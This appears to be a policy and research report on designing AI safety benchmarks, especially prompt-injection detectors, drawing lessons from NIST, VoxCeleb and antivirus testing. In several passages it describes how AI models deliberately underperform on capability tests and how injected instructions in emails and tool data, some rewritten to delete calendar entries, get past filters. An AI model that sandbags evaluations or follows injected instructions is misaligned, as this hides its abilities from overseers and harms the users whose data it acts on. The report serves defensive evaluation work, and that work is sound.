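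Some harms are also too rare to measure by testing. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. Ruling out a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, with the same confidence, would take about 30 million clean tests. A single case of a model helping with a biological weapon could be a disaster, so nobody should wait for enough cases to check a score against experience. Whether scores carry over to deployment is the wrong standard for such harms, but it is still a reasonable one for prompt injection and everyday misuse, which happen often enough for companies to compare test results with what they see in use.

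Dangerous-capability tests raise a different objection because they are meant to find the most a model could do for a skilled user. A result far above what the average user achieves is therefore not an error. Exercises that overestimate hacking ability err on the side of caution, although a large overestimate could needlessly delay a useful model. Underestimating a model's ability is more serious, and can happen if the testers give it poor tools or too little time, or if it deliberately underperforms.

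The security contests are still relevant to this kind of test, mainly for what they show about attackers. As with LivDet's new fake fingerprints in 2021, one person with a better method can show that a model can do more than was estimated.

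## Designing AI safety benchmarks from this record

Designers of AI safety benchmarks can copy the better security contests, most usefully by scoring a system on the errors that would harm its operator in practice. This matters, for example, for filters that protect AI email agents from prompt injections.

### A filter for an email agent

Suppose one incoming message in 10,000 contains an attack, and the company considers a missed attack 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless message. NIST's cost formula adds the miss rate to β times the false-alarm rate. With attacks as the target to detect, β is (1/1,000) × 9,999, or about 10.

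| | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Plain average | Cost if 1 message in 10,000 is an attack | Cost if 1 in 1,000 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Filter B | 2% | 5% | 3.5% | 0.52 | 0.07 |

Filter A results in a smaller loss than filter B, even though B has the lower average of the two error rates. Only 100 of every million messages are attacks. A lets through ten of them and blocks about 10,000 harmless messages. If each missed attack counts as 1,000 false alarms, A's total loss is equivalent to about 20,000 false alarms. B lets through two attacks and blocks about 50,000 harmless messages, for a total of about 52,000. With no filter, the loss would be 100,000, and the table shows each filter's total divided by that figure.

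If attacks become ten times as common, β falls to about 1 and B becomes the better choice. The two filters have the same cost when β is 2, which for this company means one attack in about 2,000 messages. NIST averages the cost over two values of β. A benchmark whose users face very different risks should publish the cost at each value of β, along with both error rates.

### Operating points and calibration

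The AIR 2024 benchmark scores only refusals, so it has no such operating point. Tests of injection detectors have begun to do better. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues for judging detectors at low false-alarm rates, because a detector with acceptable overall accuracy may still block too many legitimate prompts. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data. If 10% of inputs were attacks, 89% of its alarms would be correct, but if 0.1% were attacks, only 7% of its alarms would be correct.

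They trained that detector five times, and the threshold that worked best on practice data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, so a user can't simply copy a published threshold to a retrained version. NIST's 2016 plan includes a measure that penalises poor calibration without requiring anyone to choose costs or a base rate. If a system gives a likelihood ratio s, the penalty is log₂(1 + 1/s) for a true case and log₂(1 + s) for any other. NIST averages the penalties within each group, then averages the two results. A system that always answers 1, meaning "no evidence either way", scores 1. A ratio of 99 adds a penalty of about 0.01 for a true case and 6.6 for any other.

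Calibration doesn't correct every error, though. Shire and Kim roughly halved their detector's calibration error by recalibrating it, but at the usual 50% threshold it still flagged 38% of harmless prompts that mentioned security or resembled attacks. In one training run, it had given about a third of these prompts scores of 0.9 or more. Correcting those errors requires better training data.

### New data, other sources and unfamiliar attacks

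VoxCeleb kept the 2019 trials in every later test, a practice worth copying. The top two closed-track entries in 2020 had error rates of 3.7% to 3.8% on the new test, well above the previous winner's 1.42% on the old one (Nagrani, Chung and colleagues, *VoxSRC 2020*, 2020). Only the old trials showed that the new systems were better. For the related task of working out who spoke when, the organisers released the old test set as practice data and replaced it with new recordings from the same domain (*VoxSRC 2021*, 2022).

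Shire and Kim kept their test data fixed so that everyone could repeat the same test, but developers can now tune detectors to that data. By contrast, in the second phase of Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest, the organisers blocked attacks from the first phase and close paraphrases of them, so participants had to find new ones.

Testing a detector on new examples from the same source may not show how well it works on other sources. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran 15 detectors on BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code with hidden instructions, and on AgentDojo, which simulates the tools an AI agent uses. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless inputs, one detector, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. At the email company's β of 10, PIGuard's cost would be 0.15 on BIPIA and 1.08 on AgentDojo, which is slightly worse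 than having no filter.

PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. None contained the attacks in Liu's test, but they had the same form as the test inputs and came from the same generator. Training on the wording of an attack helped much less than training on inputs of the same form. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attacks in another collection, as short prompts. When Liu hid all 62 in a simulated shop's product records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the records with attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of the rest. Removing duplicate attacks from a test would leave the overlap in form and source, so the documents around the attacks should also come from a different source.

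The same applies to harmless examples. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts to a detector's training data. The false alarm rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on similar prompts they had written for the test, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections.

Splitting training and test data by time is harder for language models, because developers often don't disclose what the models trained on. Liu did this for one model used as a detector, Llama 3.1. Its training data ended six months before AgentDojo's release, so it can't have relied on memorised answers when it caught 55.3% of AgentDojo's attacks.

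A benchmark can hold back whole kinds of attack, as LivDet's organisers did with materials. In Liu's tests, PIGuard caught 93% of BIPIA injections that asked for a harmless but unrelated task, while the next best detector caught 39% and the others at most 20%. AgentDojo would not have revealed this weakness because all its injections ask the agent to take a consequential action. Shire and Kim's test of disguised attacks uses disguises that also appear in the training data, so it doesn't measure how a detector handles new ones.

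### Attackers who respond, and complete systems

Nasr and colleagues had already shown that defences with near-perfect scores against old attacks could fail against new ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) provides a repeatable way to test for this by generating new injections automatically, and finds that these injections get past most of the defences that had stopped a fixed attack. It also shows how a weak attack can make any defence look good. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so a benchmark should always report how often an attack succeeds without one.

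In LLMail-Inject, participants knew which defences they faced. Abdelnabi and colleagues counted how many attempts each team made before its first success. The average was 89 against a text filter and 506 against a language model acting as judge. This count gives an operator a better measure of an attacker's effort than the success rate per attempt, which depends on how long teams practise on each task. However, the averages vary widely and leave out teams that never succeeded.

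The contest also shows why a filter's miss rate can overstate the danger. In the first phase, about 19% of the emails that the defences detected made the assistant call its email tool, compared with 4% of those they missed. Attackers who disguised their instructions well enough to avoid detection often made them too weak to work. Shire and Kim tested detectors alone, so their benchmark can't measure this effect.

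By contrast, false alarms are a bigger problem in tasks that involve many messages, because a single one can stop the task. LLMail-Inject's organisers set their filters to flag fewer than 5% of harmless emails. If a filter flagged 5% and its mistakes were independent, a request to summarise ten harmless emails would trigger at least one false alarm 40% of the time. At filter A's rate of 1%, the figure would be about 10%. Liu measured this effect in AgentDojo, where PIGuard at its normal threshold flagged 29.5% of the harmless data that tools returned, which would have stopped 59.8% of tasks.

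### Uncertainty and data from use

If filter A misses ten of the 100 attacks in a benchmark and filter B misses two, the 95% confidence intervals for their miss rates are about 5% to 18% for A and 0.2% to 7% for B, so even a fivefold difference can be uncertain. Shire and Kim report both the variation between training runs and the uncertainty from a limited number of test cases. AIR 2024's results have no confidence intervals.

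Checking benchmark scores against real-world use requires data that mostly belong to AI companies. Weidinger and colleagues argue for such checks by analogy with medicine, where reports that medical devices failed more often for patients of some races led to new guidance on who should take part in trials. In their hypothetical AI example, monitoring might reveal that users misunderstand code that passes every test, and designers could then add a test of how easy the code is to read.

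Yu and colleagues take a step in this direction by proposing to weight scores by how common each kind of request is. They take the frequencies from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 81% of sexual requests and 85% of violent or extremist ones. After weighting, it would answer nearly ten times as many sexual requests as violent or extremist ones, because users make them more often. This is still an estimate, and WildChat's users may not be typical.

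The table rates the evidence that following each rule gives a more accurate picture of a system.

| Rule | Precedent | AI example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the operating point and costs | NIST | AIR 2024 breaks it | Strong: the best choice changes with β |
| Require calibrated scores | NIST | Liu breaks it by setting thresholds on test data | Strong for setting thresholds |
| Collect new data, keep an old subset | VoxCeleb | Shire and Kim break it | Good in speech, plausible for AI |
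| Split by time and source | Android malware tests | Liu follows it, by time for one model | Strong for source; for time, mostly from malware |
| Hold back kinds of attack | LivDet | Shire and Kim break it for disguises | Moderate |
| Let attackers respond | Malware evasion contest | *AutoDojo* and LLMail-Inject follow it | Strong |
| Report uncertainty | VoxCeleb | Shire and Kim follow it | Follows from basic statistics |
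| Test the whole system | Homeland Security's identity checks | LLMail-Inject follows it in simulation | Moderate |
| Check scores against use | Malware detectors on customers' computers | Yu and colleagues approximate it | Plausible for AI |

Most of this evidence shows that breaking a rule can produce misleading scores. This is a weaker finding than showing that a benchmark that follows all nine rules would predict performance in deployment.

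### Published checklists

In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues scored 24 AI benchmarks against 46 criteria, which they drew from published research and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users. Most of the benchmarks did not report statistical significance or make their results easy to replicate. Yu and colleagues' 37-item checklist is specific to safety. They judged that AIR 2024 fully meets seven items, partly meets 15 and misses 15.

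The two checklists have a lot in common. Under both, designers should define what a benchmark measures, explain how the score relates to the real world, report uncertainty, and guard against models having trained on the test. They should also make it possible for other people to repeat the results and suggest corrections.

Yu and colleagues go further on risk, recommending that designers weight results by how common each harm is, justify any severity scale, and add a safety margin before applying a score to deployment. They also suggest finding new risks by red-teaming, in which people try to make a model fail. But a designer could satisfy most of Reuel and colleagues' criteria with a fixed public test and no attacker. These checklists are a good guide to documentation and statistics, but designers can learn more about attackers from the security contests.

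### Objections to the rules

The costs and base rates are guesses, but leaving them out still involves a guess, because averaging the two error rates is the same as setting β to 1. With one attack in 10,000 messages, that treats a missed attack as about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, which the email company doesn't believe. The company also doesn't need exact figures, since A is better whenever β is above 2.

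Researchers can roughly measure some base rates. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for typical injection phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. If email were similar, β would be about 124, and the filters' costs would be 1.34 and 6.22, both worse than having no filter. But the search missed injections with unusual wording, and many of those it found were website owners' attempts to control AI systems that read their pages. Attackers can also aim emails at particular companies, so the rate for email could be much higher.

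The harm from a missed injection also depends on how often the agent follows injected instructions. In Khodayari and colleagues' experiments, models followed at most 8% of them. At that rate, if the company counts a miss as equal to 1,000 false alarms, it is in effect counting a successful attack as equal to 12,500. If a benchmark publishes both error rates, each company can redo the calculation with its own figures.

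Fresh data and realistic tests can be expensive. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a broad set of language-model tests, on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees and 20,000 hours on specialised chips. LLMail-Inject needed hundreds of participants to test essentially one kind of task. False alarms are much cheaper to measure. Liu collected 1,533 harmless records by replaying the correct steps of simulated shop and airline tasks, without running a language model. Detectors' rankings by false-alarm rate were also fairly similar in that simulation and in AgentDojo, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). For rankings by attacks caught, the correlation was only 0.28. A company with little money should therefore start by measuring false alarms on its own data.

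Changing the test makes results harder to compare across years. Keeping a subset of old questions in each new test helps, though developers may gradually tune their models to that subset. Running the same baseline system on every new test also helps. The baseline should be a model that the organisers can store themselves, since a company can change or withdraw a model it offers online.

Realistic tests may also spread dangerous material. LLMail-Inject reduced the risk by using a simulated mailbox and a mostly harmless goal, sending the word "confirmation" to a set address. But when Abdelnabi and colleagues paraphrased successful attacks so that they told GPT-4o to delete calendar entries instead, 45% worked. They also had a model write 500 new attacks from a summary of the contestants' methods, of which 18% worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2. A harmless goal makes the contest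 safer, but publishing the successful attacks can still help criminals.

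## Who runs a test, who may see it and what its results may be used for

A test's host decides whether to publish the attacks that worked, who may enter, how often they may try, what they may say about their scores and when to stop running the test. Organisers of security tests made these decisions very differently, and bodies that test AI models now face most of the same decisions.

### Who hosts and who pays

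NIST sells no competing products and charges no entry fee, even to foreign developers, as its *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* explains for one of its face tests. Buyers expect or require a NIST evaluation for many public and private contracts, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*.

But tests run by a government agency depend on government funding. When US government funding lapsed in October 2025, NIST suspended its face and iris tests and stopped processing submissions. Biometric Update's *Biometrics, identity services caught in crossfire of Washington funding stalemate* reports that some companies time product launches and accuracy claims to new NIST results.

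The VoxCeleb challenge's organisers came from universities and from companies such as Google and Amazon, and the Korean internet company Naver sponsored its workshops. Antivirus testing is more commercial. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body, allows testers to charge vendors for entry and for extra services, such as the chance to dispute a result. A tester that depends on vendors' fees has a reason to please them, although its results would lose their value if it rated every product highly.

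AILuminate, a benchmark that grades chatbots' responses across 12 kinds of hazard, comes from MLCommons, a consortium of AI companies and researchers. According to its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, MLCommons chose the vendors of greatest public interest for the first release and worked with them to pick one advanced and one cheaper model each. MLCommons also offered its sponsors a place in the published results. Paying for inclusion doesn't buy a good grade, but the offer affects which models a buyer can compare.

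Supporters of an industry host can argue that companies understand their products, can give testers access to them and can pay for fresh data. The argument for a public host is that it doesn't depend on the companies it grades. NIST's record supports using a public host for comparisons that buyers or regulators rely on, preferably one whose funding doesn't stop whenever a budget is late.

### Who may see the test

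The VoxCeleb organisers limited how often each team could enter. To stop teams from entering under several names, they accepted only people with university or company email addresses.

NIST's face tests are much stricter. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), developers send in compiled, encrypted software, and NIST runs it. NIST promises to use the software only for the test and not to share it without permission. In the main tracks, a developer may submit once every four months, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), so it gets at most three scores a year to learn from. In a similar agreement for a fingerprint test, NIST says entrants will have no access to the test data. The main weakness for buyers is that developers may submit software to the face test that they don't sell.

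AILuminate has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for official results, according to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*. Partnership on AI's *AI Safety in Practice* reports that participants in a 2024 workshop supported holding back part of a test so that developers can't train on all of it.

But hidden prompts are harder to protect than NIST's face images. An AI company usually runs its model on its own computers, so the tester has to send the prompts there, and the company could keep them. A contract can forbid this, and the tester can write new prompts for each round. Running the model on the tester's computers is safest. This is simple for models that anyone can download, but other companies would have to hand over their models, which are their most valuable property.

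Secrecy also prevents outsiders from looking for faults in the data. Researchers found the duplicates in the KDD Cup data because anyone could download it. The VoxCeleb organisers kept their test answers hidden, so they had to find the mistakes themselves. Huh and colleagues examined 16 pairs of recordings, supposedly of the same person, that all the leading entries of 2022 and 2023 had got wrong. Twelve pairs were mislabelled, including eight of siblings filed under one celebrity's name. The errors were too few to affect the scores, and the organisers corrected them. They released the hidden answers after the series ended.

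Delayed release is a good compromise for most tests, but questions that could help someone build a weapon stay dangerous after the test is over. A host could instead let a second independent tester check those questions in confidence. Government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union compare methods through an international network, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what evaluators should share as a question they have not resolved.

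### Who may advertise a result

| Test | Does the host name entrants? | May entrants advertise their results? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST speaker evaluations | No | No claims about winning or rank |
| NIST face tests | Yes, all of them | Yes, with a statement that NIST doesn't endorse the product |
| VoxCeleb challenge | Yes | At least one winner did |
| AILuminate | Yes, but not in its draft jailbreak test | Yes, if the claims are clear and correct |

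In the speaker evaluations, a team also needs written consent to compare its scores with a named rival's. If a team breaks the rules, NIST excludes it from future evaluations. These rules prevent misleading advertisements, but they also mean that a bank has no list of which suppliers did well.

The VoxCeleb challenge had no such ban, and in August 2023 ID R&D (2023) announced that its IDVoice product had won the open track. It said this demonstrated "best-in-class performance" for securing conversations without passphrases, but gave no error rate. The winning entry combined several models, so customers may not have received the same system. The contest also did not test for fake voices, which Huh and colleagues list as an unsolved problem for uses such as online banking. A bank could learn from the announcement that ID R&D had capable researchers, but very little about how secure a phone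 line using IDVoice would be.

Companies advertise their NIST face results too. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) said its top performance in a NIST test confirmed its leadership. The difference is that NIST publishes every entrant's results by name, so anyone can check the claim.

The US Federal Trade Commission used NIST's public test data against IntelliVision, which sold face recognition software and claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The data showed that the company's algorithm was not among the 100 best that NIST had tested by December 2023 (Faegre Drinker, *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*). The commission also accused the company of claiming, without enough evidence, that photographs and videos couldn't fool its software (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). IntelliVision settled the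 case.

Naming every participant, including those who did badly, therefore seems to have helped buyers more than banning advertisements did. A ban may still suit a research contest, where teams might avoid risky ideas or stay away if the host published their failures. AI benchmarks that companies use to sell or release models are more like the face tests.

MLCommons requires statements about AILuminate results to be clear and correct, and forbids companies from implying that it endorses them. It also counts a system as a different one after any change that affects how it works from end to end, so a company shouldn't advertise an old grade for a new version. For its draft test of resistance to jailbreaks, MLCommons used only models that anyone can download and didn't name them in the report, which is reasonable while the scoring method is itself being tested.

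### Who settles a dispute

Vendors that do badly in a test often blame the test, sometimes rightly. In early 2008 more than 40 antivirus specialists and testers met in Bilbao to agree AMTSO's charter. The founders had begun informal talks at a workshop in Iceland the year before, according to Virus Bulletin's *New security software testing standards body formed* (2008). Security Today's *Security Software Industry Takes Steps To Form Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization* (2008) reported that products had become too complex for many existing tests, and that the resulting reviews were sometimes "incomplete, inaccurate and misleading".

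AMTSO's rules deal mainly with how testers and vendors treat each other. Under its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), a tester first writes a plan explaining where the malware comes from and how scoring works. The tester must notify vendors at least five business days before the test starts. A vendor can then become a "participant" at no extra charge, with the right to check that the tester has set up its product correctly and to comment publicly on the results.

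In return, the vendor must disclose any feature that could distort the test and any unusual difference between the tested product and the one customers receive. AMTSO uses the term "golden sample" for a version built to do well in a test. During the test, vendors may not change their products to affect the result, and the tester may not give some vendors an early look at the malware. Afterwards, AMTSO reviews the vendors' comments, decides whether the tester followed the standard and publishes its decision.

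The decision covers only the procedure, and AMTSO says its standard doesn't guarantee accurate results. The standard is also voluntary. According to AMTSO's *Interview with Luis Corrons at Avast*, some AMTSO member testers don't use it. Others do, including the Polish tester AVLab (*Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology*, 2026).

Vendors find genuine faults in tests. In one test of 21 vendors' products, nine vendors gave feedback and raised 38 disputes, and the tester accepted 25 of them (AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test*). The rankings and awards stayed the same. All the disputed files had done something suspicious, so the disputes were over borderline cases.

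Vendors may gain too much power over the people who test them. In 2018 the testing company NSS Labs sued AMTSO and three vendors, alleging that the vendors were using AMTSO's standard to boycott it. AMTSO acknowledged that vendors outnumbered testers among its members, and NSS Labs said the vendors had outvoted the testers to adopt the standard. AMTSO claimed partial protection from antitrust law as a standards body, a status that requires a balance of interests. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), the US Department of Justice urged the court not to assume that AMTSO qualified.

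The court dismissed the case in August 2019 without deciding that point. Schwabe, the law firm that defended AMTSO, wrote in *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO* that the court stressed that the standard was voluntary and that NSS Labs was free to ignore it. The trade publication TechTarget reported that NSS Labs could have amended its complaint but dropped the case.

NSS Labs had also retracted poor results for a product made by CrowdStrike, one of the vendors it sued, and apologised (Dark Reading, *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'*). Vendors clearly needed a way to challenge a bad test, but it is less clear that they should have held most of the votes on the rules.

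An AI testing body could copy AMTSO's advance notice, disclosures and published comments while giving developers a minority of the votes. The rule on golden samples would be especially useful because a developer would have to state whether the model it submitted had the same instructions, filters and settings as the one its customers use.

### Who ends a worn-out test

Huh and colleagues considered the 2019 VoxCeleb test saturated once the winners' error rates fell below 1%. Building a harder test each year took up most of the organisers' preparation time. Participation fell after 2021, and the series ended in 2023. Nobody had the same control over the KDD Cup data, and researchers kept using it long after others had published its faults.

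The host of an AI benchmark could announce in advance the conditions for retiring it. It might retire a set of questions once the leading models' confidence intervals overlap, or after sending the hidden prompts to developers a fixed number of times. A test is harder to retire once a contract or law depends on it, so a regulator should avoid naming a particular benchmark in its rules.

### What governments do with the results

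The AI institutes' network, founded in November 2024, works on evaluation methods. At a 2025 meeting in San Diego, its members agreed that evaluators should state what a test is for before running it, report uncertainty and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists. They had not settled how to test complete AI systems rather than models alone, or how far to standardise reports. Participants also noted that evaluations don't always measure risk, citing scores on public benchmarks as an example. The UK coordinates the network in 2026 and planned to turn these discussions into more detailed guidance.

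The US government has gone further, and less openly. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give it access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July, and describes the result as licensing in practice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that the administration would not disclose details of its testing framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell what part benchmark scores play in these decisions, or challenge a poor test.

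The European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks an explicit legal role. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities" counts as posing a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Regulators can use benchmarks to assess those capabilities, and an annex lists benchmarks alongside other criteria, such as the computing power used in training and the number of users. The act sets no pass mark on any named benchmark.

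Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

With a fixed score in law, companies would know in advance which rules applied to them and officials would have less room to favour one company over another, but chance alone makes a single cut-off unreliable. Suppose strict rules apply to any model that completes at least half of 100 hacking tasks, and a model's true success rate is 55%. If the tasks are independent, the model will score below half about 13% of the time. A developer that could take three such tests, with new tasks each time, and report only the lowest score would escape the rules about 35% of the time. Limits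 on entries like VoxCeleb's would therefore matter even more in law than in research.

Developers can also deliberately make models underperform on tests, according to evidence cited in a review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* The review, written for the Commission's own research centre, covers about 110 publications on the faults of benchmarks. It also cites evidence that scores on safety benchmarks often rise with general ability, which lets a company present general improvement as progress on safety. Because the researchers chose publications that criticise benchmarks, their review can't show how often benchmarks work well.

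These problems make low scores on tests of dangerous abilities less reliable than high ones. A developer has little reason to inflate such a score, so a high one is good grounds for requiring further checks. A low score could be due to chance, poor testing or deliberate underperformance, so it shouldn't exempt a model from those checks without other evidence.

### Whether incident reports could supply the missing data

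In most of the security series, nobody outside the operators knew how often systems failed in use. Governments could require AI companies to report incidents, much as health providers report adverse events. A detailed case can reveal a failure that no test covered, as METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did. Designers can then add a test for that failure.

Estimating error rates from incident reports is much harder. Suppose one model has 30 reported incidents in 10 million sessions and another has 60 in 60 million. The second model has twice as many reports but a third of the rate, one per million sessions against three. A regulator that didn't know the number of sessions would wrongly conclude that the second model had the higher rate. The reported rates can mislead too. If the first company notices and reports half of its incidents and the second only a tenth, the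 true rates are six and ten per million, and the first model is safer.

Companies could reduce this problem by also checking a random sample of sessions, with safeguards for users' privacy. This would work well for common errors, such as refusing harmless requests, but regulators would still need incident reports for rare failures. If a failure happens ten times in a million sessions, checking 100,000 sessions would find only about one case.

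If each report also included the model version, evaluators could check whether models that rank high on a benchmark have fewer incidents in use. Companies may resist for the same reason that banks don't publish their miss rates. A public body could collect the figures in confidence and publish only industry averages, but buyers still wouldn't know which company's model failed most often.
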